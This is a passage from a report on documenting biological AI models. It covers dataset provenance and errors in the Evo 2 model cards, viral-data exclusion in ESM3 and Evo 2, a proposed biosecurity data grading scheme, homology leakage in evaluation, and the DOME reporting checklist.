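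MLCommons recommends that maintainers of "live" datasets, which grow continuously, keep the same version number when they only add newer data. Two laboratories could therefore download a live sequence archive six months apart, record the same version and train on different genomes. For such sources, the download date is essential, and a list of accession identifiers is even better.

### Bridge2AI

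The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started Bridge2AI in 2022 to produce biomedical datasets designed for AI from the outset. Members of the programme later published criteria for AI-ready data under seven headings: FAIR, provenance, characterisation (statistics, quality and likely biases), explainability before modelling, ethics, sustainability and computability. The ethics criteria cover how researchers acquired, managed and shared the data, so they address consent more directly than a file format does.

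The programme also turned the datasheet questions of Gebru and colleagues into a schema, a fixed set of labelled fields. Software can then search thousands of datasheets for human data with consent for commercial use, for example, or flag those with blank fields. People can still write the answers themselves, as Gebru and colleagues wanted.

Bridge2AI's criteria suit a consortium that collects its own data and can plan its documentation in advance. A small laboratory that merges six public databases can document its own steps but cannot supply information the original depositors left out. The criteria also set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum share of missing values, so two datasets of very different quality could both be well documented.

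### Minimum standards in US policy

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned a federal machine-learning subcommittee to recommend minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical, physical and other scientific data that developers use to train AI models, according to the American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The subcommittee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The plan did not contain such standards itself.

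According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the plan would require federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. It would also have agencies consider the impact of an applicant's earlier datasets when awarding grants, which would give researchers a reason to document data well. Hujber, writing for the research-policy organisation SSTI, describes a proposed programme to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal lands to provide training data for biological models.

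Congress has since taken up the same problem, though not necessarily because of the plan. On 12 March 2026, senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* in the U.S. Senate (2026), and Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The standards agency NIST would have two years from enactment to define "artificial intelligence-ready" biological data and set standards for it.

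In *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026), NSCEB, a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, argues for the bill partly on practical grounds and partly because of competition with China. It says that without common standards, researchers cannot easily combine datasets, and they lose research time to curation.

The bill leaves nearly all the content to NIST. Its definition has two conditions: researchers must generate and format the data in a way that makes them effective for training AI models, and that supports research in AI and biotechnology. The definition does not mention provenance, licences or consent. Other provisions deal with practical matters:

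- **Scope.** NIST would decide which federally funded research to cover, considering the size of the grant, the size of the dataset and the recipient's ability to produce AI-ready data.
- **Cost.** The standards must not demand resources or expertise that recipients lack, and agencies would need a way to fund compliance.
- **Existing standards.** Within a year, NIST would list the standards that federally funded biotechnology researchers already use and the datasets they have produced.
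- **Journals.** An advisory group of at least 12 people would recommend guidelines to academic journals, which is how MIAME gained much of its force.
- **Testing.** NIST and the National Science Foundation would try out the standards on sample datasets. The first test is due a year before the standards are, so they would presumably test a draft.

The requirement would cover data that researchers generate with federal money. It would not apply to privately funded developers who assemble training sets from public databases, although those developers would benefit from better records at the source. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee, and congress.wiki's *AI Ready Bio Data Standards Act* lists the bill's introduction as its latest progress.

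### Evo 2: following the genomes

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, led the development of Evo 2, and NVIDIA distributes a version with its own card. The card has a long entry on the genomes of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The procedure went as follows:

1. Arc downloaded 16,704 genomes from NCBI, the US government's sequence archive. They contained about 10.7 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Arc left out atypical genomes, genomes pieced together from environmental samples, and genomes from large projects that sequenced many isolates.
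2. It kept only contigs (continuous stretches of assembled DNA) with certain labels, such as "Primary Assembly".
3. It compared every pair of genomes with Mash, a program that estimates how different two genomes are by comparing a sample of short fragments from each.
4. It linked any two genomes with a Mash distance below 0.01, or roughly 1% difference, and treated each linked group as a cluster. It kept one genome per cluster, preferring more complete and then longer assemblies. This left 15,148 genomes.
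5. It trimmed unknown letters from the ends of contigs, cut out labelled centromeres, and dropped contigs that were shorter than 10,000 letters or more than 5% unknown. This left 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion nucleotides.

Another group could follow most of this clustering procedure, because the description includes the thresholds and the rule for choosing a representative. It is also precise enough about the linking step to show a side effect. If genome A is within 0.01 of B, and B is within 0.01 of C, all three go into one cluster even if A and C are more than 0.01 apart.

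Clustering removed 1,556 genomes, about 9%, and the final filters removed another 116, less than 1%, yet the amount of DNA fell by 35%. NVIDIA gives no nucleotide count between the first step and the last, so a reader cannot tell whether most of the lost DNA was in large near-duplicate genomes, in contigs with the wrong label or in short fragments. If a group tried to reproduce the dataset and got 15,032 genomes but 8 trillion nucleotides, it would not know which step to check.

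The card also omits the version of Mash and a list of accession identifiers. In another copy of the card, NVIDIA's *Evo2* (2025), the link for the eukaryotic genomes leads to the paper that introduced Mash, not to any genomes. The collection method field reads "Automatic/Sensors/Human" for every dataset, a label that covers nearly every way of collecting data.

### Evo 2: checking the card

A reader can find two of the card's errors without knowing any biology. The first is the download date, "05/32/2024", which doesn't exist. The card gives no release number for these genomes, so the date is the only way to tell which ones were in the archive. The intended date might be 31 May, 1 June or 23 May.

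The second is in the entry for organelles, the parts of a cell, such as mitochondria and chloroplasts, that have their own small genomes. NVIDIA gives a total of 32,241 genomes and breaks it down by type: 12,856 from chloroplasts, 1,751 from other plastids (relatives of the chloroplast), 1,613 from mitochondria, and 20 from three rarer types. These add up to 16,240, which leaves 16,001 genomes undescribed.

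Arc's own figures resolve both problems.

| Item | NVIDIA's card | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Download date | 05/32/2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Mitochondrial genomes | 1,613 | 17,613 |
| Total organelle genomes | 32,241 | 32,240 |
| Sum of the types listed | 16,240 | 32,240 |

Someone dropped a 7 from the number of mitochondria, which accounts for 16,000 of the missing genomes. The remaining one comes from an error in the total. The errors are therefore in NVIDIA's card, not in Arc's published account of the data. NVIDIA's staff may have introduced them or copied them from an early Arc draft. All three copies of the card contain the errors, including NVIDIA's *Evo 2 NIM Overview* (2025).

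Because of the dropped digit, a researcher who studies mitochondrial disease would conclude from NVIDIA's figures that mitochondria made up 5% of the organelle genomes and that chloroplasts outnumbered them eight to one. Mitochondria actually made up 55% and were the largest group. A short script that added up the parts and rejected impossible dates would have caught both errors before publication.

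NVIDIA's card also omits several kinds of training data, which matters more and which no arithmetic would reveal. Arc trained Evo 2 on RNA transcripts, RNAs that do not code for proteins, promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) and windows of DNA around genes, and the card mentions none of these. It also leaves out Arc's statement that the original OpenGenome collection excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes.

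The Arc Institute's dataset card shows how much NVIDIA omits. Arc named the whole collection OpenGenome2 and trained in two phases, first on short sequences and then on much longer ones, sampling some parts of the collection more often than others. The material that NVIDIA leaves out had about 55% of the sampling weight in the first phase. That phase included no whole eukaryotic genomes. Arc added them only in the second phase, when it trained the largest model on about 600 billion letters.

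Animal genomes had a sampling weight of 36%, so they supplied roughly 216 billion of those letters, or about 4% of the 4.9 trillion letters of animal DNA in the dataset. NVIDIA's statement that Arc trained Evo 2 on "a dataset of nearly 9 trillion nucleotides" is accurate about the dataset but a poor guide to the data used in training. A biologist interested in DNA far from any gene would want to know this. Developers who sample unevenly should publish the sampling weights next to the counts, as Arc did.

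Arc's card has mistakes of its own. Its table for the second phase lists animals as 104% of the data and plants as 96%, but the token counts in the same table put them at about 57% and 19%. On the card, Arc gives one licence, Apache 2.0, for the whole collection and asks users to cite the original databases, but does not list the terms each database sets. Hugging Face's preview of the full dataset also fails, because one file has a column that the others lack. Software can detect that kind of fault automatically, but finding a wrong number of mitochondria in a paragraph of text takes a human reader or a purpose-built check.

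An earlier version of the card for Arc Institute's *opengenome2* dataset contained only the licence line. In *add dataset card*, a user, Koshti10, proposed a fuller text with genome counts, sources and a note on the excluded viruses. Arc's current card is a different text that includes the token counts and sampling weights but not the note.

Arc has published the finished sequences, so another group can train on them without repeating the pipeline. But NVIDIA's card doesn't name the dataset, OpenGenome2, or link to it, so a reader with only that card might try to rebuild the dataset instead of downloading it.

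### AlphaGenome: saying what is missing

Google DeepMind's card for AlphaGenome, on Hugging Face, gives much less detail on procedure but is more useful for understanding how the training data differ from the released data. AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of human or mouse DNA and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a given tissue. The developers list ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5, all large public consortia, as sources. They released the training, validation and test sets along with the weights, so users can see which stretches of DNA they kept for testing.

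The developers explain that licensing restrictions prevented them from including tissue data from GTEx, which measured gene activity in tissues from deceased donors. They kept the column headers, so users can see which measurements are missing. Each example includes its chromosome and its start and end positions, which lets anyone who has the GTEx data match it to the rest.

Without that note, a laboratory that retrained the model on the released files might get weaker predictions for some tissues and blame its own code. But the note would be better placed higher up, because the developers call the released datasets "complete" earlier in the same section, and a reader who stopped there would not learn about GTEx.

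In this card, the developers say they extended each stretch of 1,048,576 letters by 4,096 to allow for shifting the sequence during training, which matches the length of 1,052,672 in the sample record. But the card gives no release numbers, download dates or filters, and refers readers to the paper for more information. Its licence section covers the code and the model's parameters but names no licence for the released data. A company's lawyer would need to know the data licence before anyone there trained on the files.

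## Recording which data were left out for safety

A licence kept some tissue measurements out of AlphaGenome's released files. Other developers deliberately leave data out of training so that the model learns less about dangerous pathogens, a practice called data exclusion. It affects virologists with ordinary research questions as well as people who hope to misuse the model. Virologists and safety reviewers both need an accurate record of what was excluded.

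### Why developers exclude data

A sequence model learns patterns from its training sequences, so leaving out a group of organisms should make it worse at modeling that group's sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained 23 models with the design of ESM-2, Meta's protein language model, some on a full protein database and others on copies with viral proteins removed.

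They then used each model to rank mutations from harmless to damaging and compared the rankings with laboratory results. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. Results on 186 non-viral sets barely changed.

Leaving some virus families out of a mid-sized model's training data also mainly worsened predictions for those families, with little effect on the others. A developer can therefore exclude a narrow group with little harm to the rest of the model, but should not expect excluding one family to weaken predictions for neighbouring families.

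Most biological data have little bearing on misuse. The most concerning data link a virus's sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads. These traits are hard to predict from a genome alone, so a model trained on measurements of them may gain an ability it could not get from sequences.

### A proposal to grade the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning by sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. Its authors include researchers at Johns Hopkins, RAND Europe, Stanford and Oxford. The BDLs do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

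| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) | Genomes, protein sequences and protein structures of these viruses | Managed access: the provider decides who may use the data, keeps logs and limits download volume |
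| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Sequences labelled with their function; laboratory tests of host range | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for viruses likely to infect people | Labelled sequences, laboratory tests and animal studies | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure research environment |
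| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Measurements on such variants | Pre-screening, with further monitoring in the secure environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the operator could also supply model cards that list prohibited uses and the safety tests a developer must run before taking a model out of the environment.

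They put the "vast majority" of biological data in BDL-0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that 1% would face new restrictions. It describes that 1% as data connecting pathogen sequences to dangerous properties, which seems to mean levels 2 to 4 and leave out BDL-1, which also covers plain sequences. Either way, the share is small. In the protein database that Maiwald and colleagues used, viruses of every kind made up 0.9% of the entries, and families that infect eukaryotes made up less than 0.3%.

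Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. Unlike the AI-ready data bill now before Congress, the scheme would also cover privately funded researchers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the same group's article in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), cites a call to prevent misuse of biological AI. More than 100 researchers endorsed the call after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

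Developers could use the levels in a model card today, but readers would need more information than the level alone. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated", because people's judgements vary so much. Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, so two laboratories could grade one dataset differently. They expect the board to replace the phrase with named virus families, data types and quantities.

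The scale also covers only viruses, so as currently worded it would place data on a dangerous bacterium in BDL-0, even if the bacterium were on a government control list. The ranking depends on the assumption that measurements of function matter more than sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the scale if models can generalise well from such data.

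Since the proposal leaves existing public archives open, anyone who trains a model on them still has to decide which data to exclude and how to describe the exclusions. Two of the best-known open biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, show how differently developers do this.

### The ESM3-open card

ESM3 generates protein sequences and structures, and users can prompt it with a desired function. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which covers the open version, devotes one of its few paragraphs to safety. It reports that the developers removed data related to viruses and "some proteins" from organisms on the USDA Select Agents and Toxins list. It also reports that they filtered potentially harmful keywords from the function decoder, the part of the model that handles descriptions of what a protein does.

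The card shows that the developers excluded data for safety, but it is much harder to work out which data. "Some proteins" could mean ten or ten million. The US government revises its select-agent lists, and the card gives no date for the version used. The agriculture department (USDA) and the health department also have separate lists, and a reader cannot tell whether the developers used the health department's.

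The phrase "related to viruses" is just as vague. It might cover only proteins that a database labels as viral, or it might also cover proteins from other organisms that resemble them. The card gives the number of natural proteins in the training data, 2.78 billion, but not the number the developers removed.

### The Evo 2 exclusion

Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data for Evo 2, but users will find this information in only some of the documents about the model. NVIDIA's technical blog post *Understanding the Language of Life’s Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* has a table comparing Evo 2 with its predecessor. The "Safety" row reads "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" for both models.

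NVIDIA's card for Evo 2 does not mention that viruses were excluded. Its paragraph on the older OpenGenome collection matches the methods section of Arc's paper almost word for word, but ends just before the sentence about the exclusion. A second copy of the card, on NVIDIA's documentation site, opens its training-data section with the same text.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2* card lists the available versions and refers readers to the code and the paper for everything else, so it does not fill the gap. The note that Koshti10 proposed for the dataset card also gave the reason for leaving data out, "to mitigate dual-use concerns", but Arc's current text does not include that note.

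The fullest account is in the paper, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They explain that they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design human viruses, and they report three checks:

- The model predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly.
- Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.
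- When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

A virologist doing legitimate research who read only NVIDIA's card could score mutations in a human virus and get plausible-looking numbers with no predictive value. The exclusion therefore belongs under out-of-scope uses as well as training data.

Arc Institute's press release, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, overstates the exclusion by describing it as covering "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". That would include bacteria, but in the paper Brixi and colleagues describe removing only viruses. They trained the model on representative genomes from across the bacteria, and the species they tested it on include those that cause tuberculosis and gonorrhoea.

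The ESM3 and Evo 2 exclusions also differ in their treatment of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which a label such as "viral data removed" would not show. Evo 2 was trained on phage data, while the ESM3-open card makes no exception for phages. In the database that Maiwald and colleagues used, about 70% of the viral entries came from phages or from viruses outside the families known to infect eukaryotes. Someone who studies phages as a treatment for bacterial infections might reasonably choose Evo 2 over ESM3-open.

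### What a usable statement contains

A reader should be able to work out whether a particular sequence was in the training data. Maiwald and colleagues come close to this standard in their description of what they removed, although they wrote a research paper rather than a model card.

| Item | ESM3-open card | Evo 2 paper | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and version | USDA select-agent list, undated | No list named; refers back to the original OpenGenome work | Virus taxonomy of 1 June 2026; release 228 of a virus-host database; named control lists |
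| Matching rule | "Related to viruses"; "some proteins" | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Taxonomic label; in the widest exclusion, also similarity to a viral protein |
| Records removed | Not given | Not given | 55,929 to 2,363,337, depending on the exclusion |
| Known gaps | Not given | General caution about later training | Corrections made by hand |
| Test of the effect | Not on the card | Three checks on viral sequences | Models trained with and without the data |

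The card should name each list the developer used and give its version. Host records and control lists change, so the same rule can remove different sequences a year later.

A developer who writes only "we removed viral proteins" leaves the matching rule unclear, and that rule can greatly change how many proteins are removed. Maiwald and colleagues removed 434,907 entries using the viral label alone. When they also removed every protein at least 30% identical to a viral one, with an 80% coverage requirement, the total rose by about 1.9 million to 2,363,337.

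A count of the entries removed lets another group check its own attempt at the same exclusion, as counts at each filtering step do for the rest of the data. The percentage removed is also useful. The four exclusions in the study ranged from 0.11% to 4.77% of the database.

Automatic matching misses some cases. Maiwald and colleagues found nine entries on the control lists that their software could not match to the taxonomy, and added them by hand. They also added three hantaviruses that cause disease in people but had no human host listed in the database. A developer who finds no such errors should describe how they checked for them.

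The best way to test the effect of leaving data out is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on all the data. Without that comparison, a poor score on viral proteins is hard to interpret, because the model might have scored poorly anyway. ESM-2, which Meta trained without excluding viruses, also does relatively badly on viral proteins. Evo 2 has no such comparison model, so nobody knows how well it would have done if its training data had included the missing viruses.

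Training a large model twice costs too much for most laboratories. They could train a pair of small models instead, but this would probably understate the effect. In the study, excluding data clearly reduced the accuracy of mutation rankings only in the two largest model sizes. A model card should also report results separately for each virus family, for the same reason the smile detector's card needed separate results for older men. Most of the drop in the largest model came from one family, the retroviruses, and accuracy hardly changed for some families.

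Here is a statement for an invented protein model:

> For safety, we excluded proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, which we identified using the NCBI Taxonomy of 1 June 2026 and Virus-Host DB release 228. We removed 126,400 entries by taxonomic label and another 310,000 that were at least 30% identical to one of them over 80% of both sequences. Together these made up 0.91% of 48 million entries. We kept phages and did not exclude any bacteria. Viruses with no recorded host may remain. On 20 viral proteins, the average rank correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on all the data. On 150 other proteins, it was 0.45 for both models. This model is not intended for use on viruses that infect animals or plants.

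The statement contains only public lists, a rule and some totals. It leaves out the excluded sequences, so it should give little help to someone with bad intentions. Maiwald and colleagues similarly published their rules and counts but withheld the models and the filtered data.

### Limits and costs

When a model's weights are open, further training can restore some of the capability that excluding data removed, so an exclusion statement does not prove that the capability is absent. Brixi and colleagues give this caution in the Evo 2 paper. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that exclusion alone is not a robust safeguard. Epoch AI likewise warns users of its catalogue of biology models not to treat a recorded safeguard as evidence that nobody can use the model for harm.

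Supporters of exclusion reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined person can get around it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the ESM-2 study, argues in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that exclusion often takes much more computing to undo than protections that developers add after training. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing it took more computing in larger models, although the amount was still modest for the largest one they tested. Wei and colleagues found that lost ability was harder to recover across more distantly related viruses, which is a reason to exclude whole groups instead of single species. This evidence supports exclusion as one layer of protection, alongside controls on access to models or data, but not as the sole justification for releasing a model that would otherwise be too risky.

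Leaving out viral data hinders virologists' research the most, because the knowledge that could help someone alter a virus can also help a laboratory track its variants or design a vaccine. The loss also grows as models improve. When Maiwald and colleagues went from their smallest model to their largest, accuracy on viral mutations rose only 36% as much for models trained without viral data as for models trained on the full data. On other proteins, it rose 99% as much. If developers keep excluding viruses, virologists' tools will fall further behind those of other biologists.

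Restricting the data at source would add delays. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines because, they note, US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises their proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic.

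Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exemption would have freed data on the new coronavirus once officials recognised the danger, but it might not have helped a laboratory that wanted to train a model on related coronaviruses beforehand, when a head start would have been most useful.

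## Reporting how well the model works

Developers often sum up a model's performance in one number, such as the share of test proteins that it labels correctly. How good that number looks depends on which proteins they tested, how they measured success and what they compared the model with. Disaggregated evaluation, which came from face analysis, reports results separately for each group to show differences that an average hides. Biological models are also harder to test because living things share ancestors, so a test protein may be a near-copy of one in the training data.

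### Homology leakage

Two proteins are homologous if they descend from a common ancestor. Such proteins usually have similar sequences and often have the same function, so a model can label one correctly by copying what it learned about the other. Homology leakage is the inflation in test scores that results when test sequences are homologous to training sequences.

Suppose a laboratory builds a model that predicts whether a protein binds zinc. It tests the model on 1,000 proteins picked at random from its dataset, half of which bind zinc. Of these, 600 have close relatives in the training data, and the model labels 92% of them correctly. On the other 400 it manages 61%. The overall score is:

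(600 × 0.92 + 400 × 0.61) / 1,000 = (552 + 244) / 1,000 = 0.796

The laboratory reports a score of 0.796 on the card, but hardly any user will get that result. Users can expect about 0.92 on a heavily studied enzyme family and about 0.61 on proteins from a newly discovered deep-sea microbe. Random guessing would give 0.5.

The score changes if the laboratory splits its data differently. The figures below are also invented. They assume that the model's accuracy on each kind of protein stays the same across splits, although in practice the laboratory would have to retrain the model for each one.

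| Split | How it works | Test proteins with close relatives in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pick any 1,000 proteins | 60% | 0.796 |
| By sequence similarity | Cluster at 30% identity and keep each cluster on one side | None | 0.61 |
| By protein family | Keep whole families out of training | None, and few distant relatives either | 0.54 |
| By date | Train on proteins published before 2025, test on later ones | 30% | 0.703 |

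The family split is harder than the similarity split. Distant relatives can share less than 30% of their sequence and still have the same shape and function, so clustering by sequence leaves some relatives of the test sequences in the training data.

A date split imitates how biologists use the model after release, on newly discovered proteins, but it does not remove leakage. If 70% of the newer proteins had close relatives in the training data, the score would be 0.827, higher than with the random split.

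The right split therefore depends on the intended use. A strict similarity split would understate the performance of a model meant only for well-known families, and a random split would overstate the performance of one meant for exploring new microbes. Reporting both takes little extra work. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (2025), which introduces a program for making such splits, treats a consistently better score on the random split as evidence of leakage.

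Developers can also report how similar each test sequence is to its closest match in the training set. *QMAP* (2026), which describes a benchmark for antimicrobial peptides, calls this the maximum identity and compares its distribution under a random split and a split at 60% identity. If the model card included that distribution, a user could see where her own protein falls in it.

### How much difference it makes

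The effect can be very large. Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The dataset's creators had removed test enzymes more than 80% identical to a training enzyme, but had not kept similar small molecules from appearing in both the training and test sets.

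The scores below are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the split keeps apart | ESP | ProSmith | FusionESP | OmniESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split: enzymes over 80% identical | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
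| Clusters of similar enzymes | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Clusters of similar small molecules | 0.548 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| Both | 0.516 | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.545 |

The models perform fairly well on unfamiliar enzymes but very poorly on unfamiliar molecules. The dataset contains 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 small molecules, so the same molecules often appear in both the training and test data. This overlap inflates the test score, just as homology between training and test proteins does. A developer whose model takes two inputs needs to check both for leakage.

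The developers of all four models acknowledged leakage and reported lower scores on unfamiliar inputs. ESP's developers, for example, reported a score of 0.96 overall and 0.71 for molecules absent from training. However, the teams tested subsets of the original test data and did not retrain the models on stricter splits.

The same experiment shows why the choice of metric matters. The dataset has about three false pairs for every true one, so a program that always answers "no" is right 73% of the time. On the strictest split, FusionESP was also right 73% of the time. A buyer who saw only the 73% accuracy figure might think the model was moderately useful.

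Leakage does not always inflate scores this much. *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* (2026) describes a model that predicts where cells attach a chemical tag, lactate, to proteins. Its AUROC was 0.913 with a random split, 0.897 when each protein was kept on one side of the split, and 0.906 when clusters at 40% sequence identity were kept together. Leaving out one source study at a time gave 0.903. These extra tests make the 0.913 believable, because the random split alone could not have shown that leakage had little effect.

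Some developers enlarge a training set by searching databases for similar sequences, which can add relatives of the test sequences even after a careful split. *Developing SCL2205* (2026) reports that doing this with just 10% of a training set produced a 5.2% overlap between the training and test sequences. The developer should repeat the similarity check after the last step that adds data.

Test data can also leak in through a pretrained model. If the zinc laboratory's classifier uses numerical summaries from a protein language model, the language model may have been trained on the test sequences, though without the zinc labels. *Ten quick tips for sequence-based prediction of protein properties using machine learning* (2022) advises removing this overlap too. If the language model was trained on most public protein sequences, removing the overlap may leave little to test on, so the laboratory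 may only be able to disclose the overlap.

### The DOME recommendations

DOME, the reporting checklist for machine learning in biology, stands for data, optimization, model and evaluation. Walsh, Fishman and colleagues drew it up with a working group from ELIXIR, the European infrastructure for biological data (*DOME*, 2021). They wrote it for the methods sections of papers, but most of the answers can go straight onto a model card. The entries below are for the zinc model.

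| Item | What the developer reports | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | |
| Provenance | Source, number of examples in each class, earlier use | UniProtKB release 2026_01; 4,500 proteins that bind zinc and 4,500 that do not; new dataset |
| Splits | Size and make-up of each part | 7,000 training, 1,000 validation, 1,000 test; half bind zinc in each |
| Redundancy | Whether the parts are independent, and how the developer ensured it | Random split; 600 test proteins have a relative in training above 30% identity, so we give separate results |
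| Availability | Where the data and exact splits are, with the licence | Public repository, CC BY 4.0 |
| **Optimization** | | |
| Algorithm | Type of method; if new, why | Two-layer neural network, a standard method |
| Meta-predictions | Whether other models supply the input, and whether their training data overlap with the test data | ESM-2 summaries; ESM-2 probably saw most test sequences, but no zinc labels |
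| Encoding | How the data become numbers | One list of 1,280 numbers per protein |
| Parameters | How many, and how chosen | 328,193; size chosen on the validation set |
| Features | How many inputs, and whether selected on training data only | 1,280; no selection |
| Fitting | Signs that the model memorised the data or learned too little | 0.95 on training data against 0.796 on test data, so some memorisation |
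| Regularization | Steps taken against memorisation | Stopped training when the validation score stopped rising |
| Configuration | Where the settings and model files are | Public repository, MIT licence |
| **Model** | | |
| Interpretability | Black box, or examples of its reasoning | Black box |
| Output | A class or a number | A class: binds zinc or does not |
| Execution time | Time for one prediction on an ordinary machine | 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer |
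| Software | Source code and a way to run it | Code and container, MIT licence |
| **Evaluation** | | |
| Method | Cross-validation, independent data or new experiments | Separate test set; no laboratory experiments |
| Measures | Metrics, and whether the field uses them | Share correct, precision, recall, and counts of each kind of error |
| Comparison | Other public methods and simple baselines | Copying the label of the most similar training protein: 0.89 with close relatives, 0.52 without |
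| Confidence | Intervals and tests of significance | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) with close relatives; 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66) without |
| Raw results | Where the individual predictions are | A spreadsheet alongside the splits |

The comparison item is the most likely to make a model look less impressive. On proteins with close relatives, the zinc model scores 0.92 and simple copying scores 0.89, so a user who cares only about those proteins might not bother installing it. The model scores lower on unfamiliar proteins, but there it beats copying by nine percentage points, which is a stronger reason to use it.

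For a share of correct answers *p* among *n* test proteins, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.61 and *n* = 400, this gives 0.61 ± 0.05. The formula treats the 400 proteins as independent. If many of them are related, the test set contains less information than 400 independent proteins would, and the true interval is wider. A better method is to resample whole clusters of related proteins many times and measure how much the score varies.

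Independence means different things in different fields, and DOME leaves the details to specialists. Walsh and colleagues give the example of models that predict which enhancers (stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity) touch which genes, where a training pair and a test pair should not share an enhancer or a gene. For proteins with several domains, the developer may need to split each protein into its domains before looking for relatives. *Interpretation of the DOME Recommendations for Machine Learning in Proteomics and Metabolomics* (2022) interprets the checklist for those two fields.

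DOME covers supervised learning, where each training example has a known answer. Walsh and colleagues left open whether it could extend to unsupervised learning, which is close to how developers train protein and DNA language models. DOME therefore suits a zinc classifier built on ESM-2 better than it suits ESM-2 itself. It also has no question about separate results by species, family or cell type, so a developer could answer every question and still report only averages.

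### The DOME registry and compliance

*DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of completed DOME reports. An author fills in an online questionnaire and submits it under their ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher. The report stays private until an administrator at the registry or a journal publishes it with an identifier that the paper can cite. Members of the ELIXIR group also wrote reports for a random selection of published papers.

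Each report gets a DOME score, which is the number of valid answers divided by the number of questions. A laboratory with 18 valid answers to 21 questions would score 0.86. The software counts a field as skipped if it is empty or contains "No" or "not assigned", so the score measures completeness more than quality. A laboratory would probably get credit for fully describing a data split with severe leakage, but it would get none for truthfully answering "No" on confidence intervals. Attafi and colleagues call the score a preliminary measure.

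They give no figures for how well papers comply. The closest thing to a compliance study is a publisher's paper, *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research* (Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues, 2026). It reports on 55 submissions to the journals *GigaScience* and *GigaByte* whose authors filled in DOME reports. In-house curators checked each report for completeness, and the editor then sent it to the reviewers.

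The 53 reports from *GigaScience* made up 19% of the registry, so it held about 280 reports in total. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, lists 43,931 articles from 2024 alone that mention machine learning. Many of those are clinical and outside DOME's scope, but the registry still covers a tiny part of the field.

Filling in a report may take less time than developers fear. The authors Edmunds and colleagues surveyed took an hour on average, though only 13 replied. None of the 13 had used a machine-learning standard before, and all were positive or neutral about it. However, the registry's curators needed about eight hours for AlphaFold2, the protein structure predictor.

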